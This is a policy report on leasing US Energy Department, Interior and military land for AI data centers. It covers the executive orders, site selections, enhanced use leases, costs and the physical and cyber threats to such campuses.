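# Siting AI data centers on US federal and military land and protecting them from attack

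## What an AI data center is and how it can be attacked

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialized chips that train or run artificial intelligence models. The largest draw as much electricity as a city and cost tens of billions of dollars. Since 2025 the US government has offered companies land for them at Energy Department facilities, military bases and other federal property. Over roughly the same period, analysts, officials and investors have called for protecting data centers the way armies protect their installations, with guards, air defense, and blast-resistant or underground construction. Location and protection are separate decisions, since a company could build an ordinary, unprotected data center on an air base or a bunker on private land.

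### The parts of a campus

The computers stand in data halls, in rows of tall cabinets called racks. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by the research group Epoch AI, one common Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, holds 72 AI chips in a cabinet a little over two meters high. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center uses. Placing the chips close together lets them exchange data quickly but makes them too hot for fans alone to cool. A liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water, which carries it out of the hall to chillers, which are large refrigeration machines. Some chillers work with cooling towers that evaporate water, while others draw outdoor air across their coils. Both designs need open air, so the equipment sits on the roof or in rows around the building.

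Electricity comes in through a substation, where transformers lower the grid's high voltage to a level the buildings can use. Some campuses also have their own gas turbines. The plan for Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's campus in Texas, was to start on gas and connect to the grid later. When the main supply fails, backup generators, usually diesel, take over. The plans for one data center in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, list 238 of them.

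To find AI data centers in satellite images, analysts look for cooling units, generators and substations, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists as the features that distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories. So most of the equipment that identifies a campus has no roof over it. But substations in China are often enclosed in buildings, and Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, though Epoch expects that design to become less workable as chips run hotter.

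A data center also has fiber-optic cables, which connect it to its users and to other data centers, and control systems, which run its machinery. Programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers, operate the power and cooling equipment. A baseboard management controller on each server's main circuit board monitors temperature and voltage and keeps working even when the server is off. Harris and Harris (2025) point out in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the firm Gladstone AI, that a single Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of the world's baseboard management chips. They call these chips a "soft underbelly" of AI server security.

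How long a damaged site stays offline depends on which parts were damaged. Harris and Harris found that many critical components are back-ordered for years and are exposed even in the most secure buildings, but they withhold the names of the most exposed ones. They also list transformers and generators among the goods that American builders buy largely from China, and they expect waits to lengthen as China builds its own data centers. They think special government authorities could shorten the waits considerably, though perhaps not enough. Most chip fabrication takes place in Taiwan, and a buyer under export controls may find no replacement chips at all. Rebuilding a site from nothing would take as long as building it did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) reports that the sites Epoch follows take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt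 of capacity.

An owner also cannot hide or move an AI data center. The Abilene site covers 875 acres and had around 3,000 construction workers from several organizations in July 2025, which makes it hard to vet everyone who learns the layout. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* contrasts data centers with American B-1 bombers, which the Air Force flew out of Britain in October 2026 when it wanted them elsewhere.

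### The reference campus and its price

The worked examples use an imaginary one-gigawatt site, called the reference campus, that costs 50 billion dollars to build and equip. This size is realistic, since Epoch forecast in November 2025 that five American sites, including Abilene, would reach about a gigawatt during 2026.

The price is the low end of a range that Larry Fink, chief executive of the asset manager BlackRock, gave at a conference on May 5, 2026. He described one-gigawatt data centers as investments of 50 or 75 billion dollars, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *New Republican Legislation Could Be Arming BlackRock-Owned Data Centers*. Fink has an interest in the subject because a BlackRock consortium agreed in 2025 to buy the operator Aligned Data Centers.

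Independent estimates are lower. Epoch's current model puts the cost of a gigawatt delivered to the computers at 38 billion dollars, of which 26 billion pays for servers and networking and 12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. If the gigawatt must also power cooling and other overheads, the estimate falls to about 30 billion, because the site can run fewer servers. Equipment makers give higher figures. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, said a gigawatt of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin machines will cost up to 47 billion dollars, with 3,557 racks at about 9.1 million each. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), the brokerage Bernstein had estimated 35 billion a year earlier, while Nvidia was telling investors 50 to 60 billion.

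Fifty billion dollars is therefore a high but defensible figure for a campus with the newest chips. None of these estimates reaches $75 billion. The reference campus would hold about $34 billion of servers and networking and $16 billion of everything else if its value were divided in Epoch's proportions, and Foxconn's rack prices imply nearly the same split. Roughly two thirds of the money is in the data halls, and the remaining third includes the chillers, generators and transformers outside, which the halls need to run.

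Assuming a high price for the campus makes any protection look cheap. A 500-million-dollar wall is 1 percent of the round figure of 50 billion dollars, but 1.3 or 1.7 percent of Epoch's two figures.

### What an attacker might want, and how

An attacker may want to destroy the site. At the reference campus, the owner could lose up to 50 billion dollars of property and would need years to rebuild.

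An attacker could also stop a data center from working for hours, weeks or months while leaving most of the campus intact, which may be nearly as useful as destroying it. In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and operating a data center with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs 8.5 billion dollars a year, or about 23 million a day. Most of that is the annual cost of the machines and buildings, which the owner bears even when they are idle. The model assumes ordinary commercial use. A government that believed it was in a race to build a decisive technology would measure the loss in time, and Harris and Harris argue that a delay of months could determine who wins such a race.

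The remaining aim is to steal or corrupt what the site holds. The main target for theft is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies them has the model. An attacker may also tamper with a model or its data so that the model malfunctions later, ideally without anyone noticing. In both cases the attacker wants the site to keep running, so a campus that has never had an outage may still have had its weights stolen.

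An AI data center can be attacked by drones, missiles, cyberattacks or insiders. Drones range from hobby aircraft carrying a small explosive charge to long-range military models. A one-way attack drone carries an explosive and destroys itself when it hits its target. Missiles fly faster than drones, usually carry larger payloads, and belong mostly to states. Cyberattacks work through networks and software. An insider is a person with authorized access, such as an employee, contractor or supplier, who misuses that access.

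| Means | Destroy the site | Interrupt it | Steal or corrupt what it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | Parts of it; a whole campus would take many | Yes | No |
| Missiles | Yes, in sufficient number | Yes | No |
| Cyberattack | Only in part, through control systems | Yes | Yes |
| Insiders | Parts of it | Yes | Yes |

Every means of attack on the list can interrupt a site, so interruption is the hardest aim to rule out. Explosives cannot steal model weights, so a gun that shoots down every drone does not protect the weights from theft. One qualification to the "no" entries is that a bomb, though it cannot copy data, can erase the only copy. Customers of Amazon's cloud business lost data this way after Iranian drones hit its Gulf data centers in March 2026.

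Defenses can also be divided into active and passive. Active defense stops an attack before it lands, by jamming, shooting down or arresting the attacker. Passive defense reduces the damage from attacks that do land, through walls, burial, spacing, spares and backups. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers got back to work through passive defense, by restoring backups or copying data to other regions. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian operators have begun to strengthen the defenses around their outdoor engineering equipment, and that local experts concede data centers traditionally weren't designed with air attack in mind. Passive defense also works at the scale of a country. *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (American Security Project, 2026) recommends building additional data centers so that the loss of one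 matters less.

Redundancy offers less protection, though, when a company concentrates its largest training run at one site. Epoch judged in an explainer that companies would probably keep doing this for about two years, because single sites were growing fast enough to hold the biggest runs, but it said this was far from certain.

### Where the call for military protection came from

The comparison with military bases predates the drone strikes and arose from concern about espionage. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had dismissed, published a widely read series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. In its chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he calls for data centers with no connection to outside networks and with physical security "on par with most secure military bases". This would include fortifications, staff with security clearances, an on-site response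 team, heavy surveillance and extreme control of access. The same rules would cover data centers that run finished models as well as those that train them, since both hold the models' weights.

Almost all of this is meant to prevent theft. Aschenbrenner wants to protect the model weights and the "algorithmic secrets" (the technical methods behind a model), above all from Chinese intelligence. The case for government involvement rests on an unnamed security expert's estimate that, even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights of a very advanced model if it made this its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could reduce the chance to single digits. The chapter mentions special operations teams, but bombardment is not part of its argument, and a fence, a guard force and a vetting office would address most of the threats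 it describes. Aschenbrenner also admits to having no background in government security and refers readers to the research organization RAND for the details.

Gladstone AI's April 2025 report adopted the argument about theft and added the threat of sabotage. It recommends protecting model weights at SL5, the highest of five security levels, which are ranked by how capable an attacker the developer can keep out. Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year on the work and interviewed more than 100 specialists. In November 2024 they visited a working data center with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals to see it as an attacker would.

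The report's best-known figures come from that visit. One former operator judged that a strike able to destroy a key component could cost under $20,000. When Harris and Harris asked the data center's head of security how long it would take to get back online, he or she answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris combined the two answers into an estimate that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months.

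The evidence for this ratio is thin: one practitioner's estimate, which assumes the attacker already has the necessary parts, and one manager's guess in conversation. Nobody ran a test. The method and the component are redacted for good reason, but this means no outside engineer can check the claim. The $2 billion is the value of the facility, not the damage. On Epoch's figures, a data center worth that much, including its machines, costs about $220 million to own and run for half a year, so the loss from six months of idleness would be closer to that sum, plus repairs. Even so, the loss would be several thousand times what the attacker spent.

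It is also unclear how far the result applies to a larger site. Epoch estimates about 147 megawatts for each building at Abilene, so a one-gigawatt campus might have about seven. If one building lost its equipment, the others would keep running, but they would all stop if they lost something they share. How designers divide power and cooling among the buildings may matter as much as wall thickness.

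The report also says that the weakness is easy to fix, though this is repeated less often. According to one of the operators, simple and cheap additions would block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. Harris and Harris recommend that builders involve people with experience of sabotage operations at the design stage, and test small prototypes before committing to a full site. Their goal is to make attacks difficult enough that the United States could tell who was responsible and threaten retaliation, not to make sites impenetrable. That reasoning applies better to covert sabotage in peacetime than to open war, where the defender already knows who is attacking.

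The evidence since then has come from open war. Besides the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026. These attacks show that cheap aircraft can stop a data center. The security manager's guess about duration also looks realistic. In September, six months after the Gulf strikes, Amazon concluded that it could not restore the data and services it had hosted at two of the damaged facilities and nowhere else. The strikes are less useful for judging the cost estimate, because states with arsenals carried them out against sites within range of their drones. They provide little evidence about whether a lone team with $20,000 could do the same in Texas.

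Fink's remarks in May show that the worry still reached the United States. *BlackRock CEO Larry Fink Declares a Pre-Emptive War Against American Citizens*, a Grabien page much angrier than the speech it reproduces, has the longer transcript. In it, Fink first discusses rebuilding in the Gulf, where he says many more things will have to go underground, and then raises the possibility of a domestic terrorist in the United States with a $3,000 drone. These attackers are very different, since a buried hall in the Gulf has to survive a state's weapons, perhaps fired in salvos, while the American site in Fink's example has to deal with one small aircraft launched nearby.

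## How Energy Department and other civilian federal land was opened to data centers

President Joe Biden began the federal land programs on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office and fourteen months before Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. His executive order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), told the Defense and Energy Departments to find at least three sites each, if possible, for companies to lease for "frontier" AI data centers, meaning ones able to train a model at or near the state of the art. The companies would own what they built and pay for everything, including environmental reviews, new power lines, eventual demolition and the fair market value of the land. They also had to bring in enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour.

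### Biden's security conditions

Biden made security a condition of leasing the land. Each applicant had to submit a plan for protecting the site from physical, cyber and other threats, including rules on which people and materials could enter. Winning applicants' leases would require them to meet technical standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including standards for protecting model weights. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its AI Safety Institute would choose the standards. Developers also had to work with the institute to test their models for national security risks, disclose their funding sources, and limit the role of any investor or contractor the two departments objected to on security grounds.

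Most of these terms deal with spying, in line with the concerns of 2024. "Physical security" could have meant anything from a fence to a concrete roof, because NIST had not yet chosen the standards. The order's ten criteria for picking sites include suitable terrain, nearby transmission lines, fast telecommunications and acceptable air quality, but none concerns how easy a site would be to defend. The departments could also leave out lease terms they thought conflicted with national defense or the public interest. President Donald Trump revoked the order six months later, so nobody can know how strict the leases would have been.

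### Sixteen candidate sites

Trump's Energy Department kept Biden's idea of leasing and his target year. On April 3, 2025, while Biden's order was still in force, it asked companies how they might build AI data centers on 16 of its sites. The department's announcement, *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), credits two of Trump's own orders, one on AI and one on energy. Its target for starting operation is the end of 2027, the date by which Biden had wanted his sites at full capacity.

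The official reasons for opening the land were speed, electricity and American leadership in AI. The department said the sites already had energy infrastructure and that permits for new generation such as nuclear could be fast-tracked there. Companies would also be near government research laboratories and could work with them on power systems and hardware. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project" and used the word "secure" once, about the energy supply.

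### What "critical defense facility" means

On May 23, 2025, Trump told the Energy Secretary to begin the process of designating AI data centers as "critical defense facilities", where appropriate. The instruction takes up one paragraph of *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), an order mostly about reactors. The order also requires the Army to start running a reactor on a domestic base by September 30, 2028, and sets the Energy Department a goal of having one working at one of its own sites within 30 months, by late November 2027.

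The data centers can be at Energy Department facilities or merely "operated in coordination with" them, so a campus on private land might qualify too. The order only starts the process of designating them and leaves the choice of sites open, although *President Donald J. Trump Deploys Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), the White House fact sheet issued with it, states that the Secretary must designate the data centers.

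The label comes from electricity law and does not promise troops. Trump's order cites section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in 2015. It lets the Energy Secretary designate facilities that are critical to national defense and vulnerable to losing the electricity they buy from outside suppliers. If the president then declares a grid security emergency, for example because of a cyberattack or physical attack on the grid, the Secretary can order utilities to protect or restore the equipment that serves those facilities. The facility's owner pays the extra cost. Trump's order adds that the electrical equipment a designated data center needs, including power plants, counts as "defense critical electric infrastructure" wherever the law allows.

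The label would help the reference campus if the grid failed, because the Secretary could tell a utility to reconnect the campus ahead of other customers. It would not fund guards, walls or interceptors, and the authority to stop drones comes from other laws. It would also do little if attackers hit the campus's own chillers, because a data hall cannot keep running without cooling, even if it has power. The order's instruction to speed up security clearances covers nuclear energy work, not data center operators.

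### The July 2025 order and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, in Section 4 of a new order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). The new order requires the Energy and Interior Departments to offer companies "appropriate authorizations" for sites on the departments' land, after consulting industry, and to consult the Commerce Department about which companies get them. It also speeds up environmental reviews and requires the Environmental Protection Agency to look for contaminated land that data centers could reuse.

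A project can qualify for this help in any of four ways: its sponsor commits $500 million, it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, it protects national security, or a department designates it. Security is therefore not a requirement. The reference campus would exceed the spending threshold a hundredfold, so it would qualify even with no physical security.

All the security conditions in Biden's order ended with it: the site protection plan, the technical standards, the cooperation on testing models, and the disclosure of investors. The clean power requirement ended too. The new order's only security condition on land applies to military bases, where leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations". The Energy Department can still write security terms into each of its leases, but the president no longer asks it to.

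Biden wanted companies to bear all the costs, but Trump's order told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. The government can normally attach conditions to public money, but the order doesn't make this support conditional on security.

The administration's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a list of recommended policies released with the order, covers security in more detail. It calls for high-security data centers that are "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". SL5, the top security level for model weights, is meant to keep out roughly the same attackers. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would write new technical standards for these data centers with help from industry.

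But the passage covers only data centers for military and intelligence use. The stated reason is that AI will probably handle some of the government's most sensitive data. A company training its next commercial model on leased federal land would not be covered, although a foreign intelligence service might want the model's weights just as badly. The law firm Latham & Watkins also notes that the plan is not formally binding and requires nothing of agencies or companies.

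Two of the plan's other recommendations apply to commercial sites. The first is that defense and security agencies offer to help AI developers protect themselves against hackers and insiders. The second is to keep information and communications technology from foreign adversaries out of AI infrastructure, including its energy and telecommunications systems. This addresses part of the supply-chain concern that Harris and Harris raised, though it might not cover a Chinese transformer with little or no electronics. It also would not change the industry's reliance on ASPEED's management chips, because ASPEED is based in Taiwan, which is not an adversary.

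### The four chosen sites, and a fifth

The Energy Department narrowed its 16 candidate sites to four on July 24, 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. All four originated in the country's nuclear program. The requests for proposals for Oak Ridge and Paducah came in October and November 2025, although World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) dates all four requests to September.

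The Energy Department started with Idaho National Laboratory, whose land covers about 890 square miles. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the department asked for applications by November 7, 2025, and expected to announce its selection on December 19. Projects had to combine a data center with new energy generation and storage, and to be viable without direct government funding.

Savannah River is nearly as large, at 310 square miles. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease there in phases. World Nuclear News reports a plan for a one-gigawatt data center, the same size as the reference campus, with two gigawatts of generation on site. The generators would burn natural gas at first and later be replaced by advanced nuclear reactors. *Savannah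 River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (Van Brimmer, 2026) describes plans for six giant AI data centers nearby, along the Georgia-South Carolina border, with energy needs rivaling New York City's. Their electricity would come from power plants that draw water from the river.

The most detailed plan is for Paducah, where the government used to enrich uranium. On July 29, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) named the investment firm Brookfield as developer and operator of a 1.8-gigawatt campus. NextEra Energy would build two gigawatts of gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of battery storage at or near the site. The department puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. That is about $56 billion per gigawatt, including power equipment, which is close to the price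 of the reference campus. Kentucky's utility regulator still had to approve the power contract when the plan was announced.

The Energy Department has turned down companies' proposals to build data centers at Oak Ridge, as Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* in August 2026. The department had offered two parcels there, of 95 and 150 acres, together little more than a quarter the size of the Abilene site, and the companies had submitted their proposals by the deadline of December 1, 2025. A spokesman said only that the department was concentrating on other sites and had not ruled out data centers at Oak Ridge. The two surrounding counties were introducing two-year bans on new data centers, but these do not apply in the city of Oak Ridge, and the spokesman did not give them as a reason.

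Portsmouth, an Ohio site that was not among the four, was one of those that displaced Oak Ridge. Like Paducah, it is an old uranium enrichment plant, and both are still undergoing extensive cleanup and decontamination, according to a republished wire report, *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). The department announced a project at Portsmouth in March 2026, according to the same report. By July, Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of roughly $250 billion so that OpenAI could lease a campus on a federally owned Ohio site, apparently Portsmouth, according to *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026). The government controls the power there, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was helping to decide which AI company would get it.

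A data center on one of these sites may be outside the fences of a nuclear weapons plant. Savannah River and Idaho hold nuclear materials, and the Energy Department keeps guard forces at both, but those forces protect the government's property, and a tenant's building may be well outside the areas they watch. At Oak Ridge, 83 of the 150 acres in the larger parcel belong to a national historical park.

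### Interior Department land

The Interior Department manages far more land than the Energy Department, mostly in the West. Biden wanted Interior's Bureau of Land Management to find places for clean power plants that would supply data centers on Defense and Energy Department sites, and he also asked for at least five geothermal energy zones. Trump's July 2025 order, which replaced Biden's, lets Interior offer land for the data centers themselves. A September 2026 report counted proposals on at least 17,600 acres in six Western states, about twenty times the area of the Abilene campus.

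That number measures companies' interest. A proposal can still fail for lack of water, power or money before construction begins, and firm evidence of progress would be a lease or right-of-way grant in the Bureau's land records. Public land also offers the least protection of any federal property, because most of it is open to hikers, hunters and ranchers and it has no garrison. A company that built there would have to provide its own security, as it would on private land.

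### The official reasons against the record

Officials' main promise was speed. The middle column below gives the deadlines in Biden's order, which stopped applying in July 2025. Trump's Energy Department never adopted the intermediate steps, but it set its own target of the end of 2027 for data centers to start operating.

| Step | Biden's deadline | What happened at Energy Department sites |
|---|---|---|
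| Name sites | February 28, 2025 | 16 candidates on April 3, four chosen on July 24, 2025 |
| Ask for proposals | March 31, 2025 | September to November 2025 |
| Choose developers | June 30, 2025 | July 2026 at Savannah River and Paducah |
| Start construction | January 1, 2026 | Department still completing leases for Paducah and Portsmouth in August 2026 |
| Operate | December 31, 2027, at full capacity | Paducah construction due to finish in 2031 |

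The last row is slightly unfair to Paducah, because its first halls could open before builders finish the last ones. Even so, the Paducah announcement came only 17 months before the end of 2027, and the fastest site Epoch AI tracks takes a year of construction to reach a gigawatt. A federal data center could meet the target only with a small first phase, built about as fast as anyone has ever built one. Abilene, meanwhile, was due to reach a gigawatt in 2026. Federal ownership may have sped up some permits, but choosing the developers took over a year from the first announcement, a step that a company buying private land can skip.

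The claim about electricity is better supported, though not fully. The Department of Energy lists existing transmission lines, water supply and fiber connections among Paducah's attractions. These are valuable, but the site lacks enough generation. The plans for Paducah and Savannah River each call for two gigawatts of new generation, so the developers are supplying the power themselves. The department gives nuclear power as an example of generation that could get permits quickly at these sites, but any nuclear power would come later. Savannah River would start on gas, and the Paducah announcement includes no reactor.

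The department promises that Paducah will have more capacity than it needs and will send the excess to the grid, which should help to lower bills. But with two gigawatts of gas plants and a 1.8-gigawatt campus, the excess would be only 0.2 gigawatts when everything is running, and batteries store electricity without generating any. If a large turbine went down for maintenance, a campus at full load could draw power from the grid instead of supplying it. Savannah River would have much more excess, with two gigawatts for a one-gigawatt data center. Both are nominally private investments. The Idaho solicitation did not commit to any direct subsidy, though the July order leaves federal loans and grants available.

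The documents require less of developers on security than on any other subject. When Wright and other officials connect these projects to national security, they mean that the United States should have more computing power than China. A data center serves that purpose only while it is running and its contents are safe. Yet neither the July order nor the Paducah announcement requires a company to protect model weights, vet its staff, or put a roof over its transformers. Such terms would now have to go in the leases. The government is in a good position to insist on them because it owns the land and, in Ohio, also has a say in which company gets the electricity.

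## How the military leases base land to data center developers

Between October 2025 and November 2026, the Army and the Air Force offered data center developers land on 19 bases. Trump ordered the military in July 2025 to look for sites, but both branches could already lease them under section 2667 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. These agreements, called enhanced use leases, are long leases of land that the military owns and wants to keep. The tenant pays in cash or in services to the base.

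### How an enhanced use lease works

Land qualifies for leasing if the service controls it, does not currently need it, and has not declared it "excess", the government's term for property it is ready to give up. This rules out a range where troops train every week, because the service still needs it, and a disused depot that the Army wants to get rid of, because it is excess.

The service must normally hold a competition if the lease will last more than a year or is worth over $100,000, according to the law's text on FindLaw. The Army's first competition for data centers, which closed on February 23, 2026, covered land at Fort Bliss and Fort Hood in Texas, Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Under the notice, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the developer finances, designs, builds, owns and runs the data center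 for 50 years, then removes it and restores the land. The project must be viable without Army contributions.

After the Army chooses a winner, the Army Corps of Engineers negotiates with that company alone and handles the environmental review. If the land's market rent is over $750,000 a year, federal law also requires the service to report the lease to the armed services committees in Congress.

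By default, a lease under section 2667 can last no more than five years, and the service can revoke it at any time. The service's Secretary can override either term by deciding that doing so would serve national defense or the public interest. A 50-year lease requires the Secretary to override the five-year limit. Developers will presumably want the revocation term overridden too, because no lender would lend much of the reference campus's $50 billion for buildings on land that the Army could take back next month.

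The rent must be at least the fair market value of the lease, which the Army appraises. Cash rent goes into a Treasury account. The service can spend only what Congress appropriates from that account, and must reserve at least half for the base where the land was leased. Payment in kind doesn't need an appropriation. The tenant can repair buildings, construct new ones, supply electricity or provide facilities at any base the Secretary picks. CoStar's *Pentagon's real estate mission* reports that the Army prefers to receive infrastructure, electricity or computing power, possibly for this reason, while the Air Force wants cash. CoStar also found analysts worried that rent in kind makes a project's income harder to predict and value.

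The law also forbids a lease that commits the Defense Department to pay more than $500,000 a year, so the Army cannot use the lease to promise large purchases of computing. It has to accept computing from the developer as rent or buy it under a separate contract.

Rent for bare land would cover the cost of little computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, or $8.5 million per megawatt. The 1,384-acre plot at Fort Bliss would have to rent for about $6,100 an acre a year to cover one megawatt. However, fair market value is only the minimum rent, so the Army can negotiate for more, and its appraiser may value the desert there as data center land.

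### Fort Bliss and Dugway

On March 26, 2026, the Army announced the first two developers it had chosen (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). It picked the investment firm Carlyle for about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, next to El Paso. It picked CyrusOne, a data center operator owned by funds that KKR and BlackRock manage, for about 1,201 acres at Dugway, in the western Utah desert. The Army projected that the Fort Bliss data center would start operating in fiscal year 2027 and the Dugway one in fiscal year 2029.

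Neither company appears to have signed a lease. The March announcement described the selections as conditional and the deal as "not yet final". In late April, Army officials told reporters that they had no definitive agreement with Carlyle, and in May they still had not signed a term sheet, the outline that comes before a lease. But *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published by In These Times in December 2026, states that Carlyle has leased the Fort Bliss land, apparently based on a Military.com report. Carlyle may have signed by then, or the wording may be imprecise. In April, The Texas Tribune wrote that Carlyle "is leasing" the land in the same article that reported there was no agreement.

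The start dates refer to small first phases. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, said Fort Bliss would begin with about 100 megawatts of computing, a tenth of the reference campus. He said it would be running by the end of 2027, although fiscal year 2027 ends on September 30. By 2029 the site would need three gigawatts. El Paso Electric, the local utility, has about 2.9 gigawatts of generation, and its customers have never used much more than 2.3 gigawatts at once. Army officials said gas turbines were the most likely source of power but hadn't decided whether the utility or an independent company would build them.

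Three gigawatts on 1,384 acres is about 460 acres per gigawatt, roughly half what the Abilene campus uses, and the power plant may have to fit on the same plot. That leaves little room to set buildings back from the boundary or from one another.

The published costs are too low for this scale. CRE Daily's *Data Center Development Accelerates on Army Bases* estimates that each project will cost $2 billion. On Epoch's figures, that would pay for the buildings, land and utility works of a data center of about 170 megawatts, but not its computers. Three gigawatts at the price of the reference campus would cost $150 billion, so the $2 billion can only be the price of an early phase.

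The size of the Dugway project is less certain. KSL's *Goshute Indian tribe voices opposition to U.S. Army data center proposal* reports that the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians, a nearby tribe, expects it to use 500 megawatts. The news aggregator Particle News gives a figure of roughly one gigawatt, but this is weak evidence.

The Texas Tribune reports that Carlyle plans to use most of the computing capacity at Fort Bliss for its own business, and that the military will have a more secure portion. Carlyle is an investor, not an AI developer, so it will presumably rent its share to AI or cloud companies. The Army plans to use its portion for purposes including drone warfare, targeting and the database that records every soldier's pay. Major General Curtis Taylor, who commands Fort Bliss, gave protection as a reason for building there, saying "we have to protect those servers." But that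 reason applies most clearly to the Army's servers, which will be the smaller part of the site.

### The nine-base offer of November 2026

The Army made a second and larger offer in November 2026. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, lists nine bases in nine states:

- Joint Base Lewis-McChord, Washington
- Fort Bragg, North Carolina
- Fort Hood, Texas
- Fort McCoy, Wisconsin
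- Fort Rucker, Alabama
- Pine Bluff Arsenal, Arkansas
- Blue Grass Army Depot, Kentucky
- Tooele Army Depot, Utah
- Sierra Army Depot, California

Fort Bragg and Fort Hood were also in the first competition, so the Army probably failed to find a suitable developer for them the first time. Proposals are due on January 18, 2027.

The new leases last 25 years, half as long as the earlier ones, and may be extended. The shorter term matters more for a power plant, which can run for decades, than for computers, which companies replace every few years. Yet the Army most wants power plants. It prefers a power plant and a data center together and will consider a power plant alone, but according to the solicitation, "proposals for a data center-only will not be considered" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*).

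If the public grid fails, the developer must restore power within an hour and keep the base running for at least 14 days, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Army had set a looser rule in June, when it offered land for power plants at seven other bases. Those plants would have to supply the base during any outage longer than four hours, also for at least 14 days (U.S. Army, *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*, 2026). They would do this by islanding, which means running on local generators with no connection to the public grid.

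The rule protects the base, not the data center. As reported, it would let a developer shut down its computers in a long outage and send the electricity to the base. A plant big enough for a gigawatt of computing could probably supply both, because a base needs far less than that. Two weeks is also well short of the Pentagon's own goal. Cook reports that new rules will require most US bases to manage for at least three months without outside supplies.

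### Air Force and Navy sites

The Air Force was first to offer land, on October 15, 2025. It chose five bases: Arnold in Tennessee, Edwards in California, Davis-Monthan in Arizona, Robins in Georgia and Joint Base McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst in New Jersey. The sites total about 3,100 acres, with leases of up to 50 years, according to AVweb's *Air Force to Lease Base Land for Private AI Data Centers*. Each project must cost more than $500 million and use at least 100 megawatts. In April 2026 the Air Force added 4,700 acres at three bases in Alaska, with proposals due on June 29.

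These data centers have even less to do with military computing than the one at Fort Bliss. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, the sites will mainly serve commercial customers, and the service neither requires nor guarantees any use of its own. An Air Force unit that wanted computing from one would have to negotiate a separate agreement. The service gets rent and, where the developer builds a dedicated power source, the first chance to buy its electricity during a grid outage. That is a weaker claim than the Army's 14 days, because the Air Force still has to negotiate for any power it takes.

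Much less is public about the Navy, which can lease land under the same law. Its best-known case is in San Diego, where a Navy data center plan has provoked a backlash and a congressman has pushed for military housing. The news site Task & Purpose covered that dispute and the Army's plans. *Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) describes the latter.

### What the solicitations ask about security

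A data center on a military base may be more secure, depending on where the base's fence runs and what the lease requires. Army Times (2026) suggests that a base could provide an extra level of security, and CoStar lists "established security perimeters" among the attractions for developers.

Section 2667 itself lets developers build to ordinary commercial standards, with "force protection safeguards" appropriate to the building's use and location. Force protection is the military's term for protecting its people and property from attack. The law does not define "appropriate", so a military service could accept a chain-link fence or insist on blast walls.

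The Army's first competition went further. Bidders had to submit a plan for cyber, physical, supply-chain and other security risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*. This requirement resembles the site protection plan in Biden's revoked order, but without the federal technical standards meant to accompany it. The public notice sets no minimum for guards, walls or defense against drones. The lease may be stricter, and bidders had to accept its main terms without further negotiation. Federal landlords can also keep inspection rights and apply their security rules during construction and operation, according to Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026).

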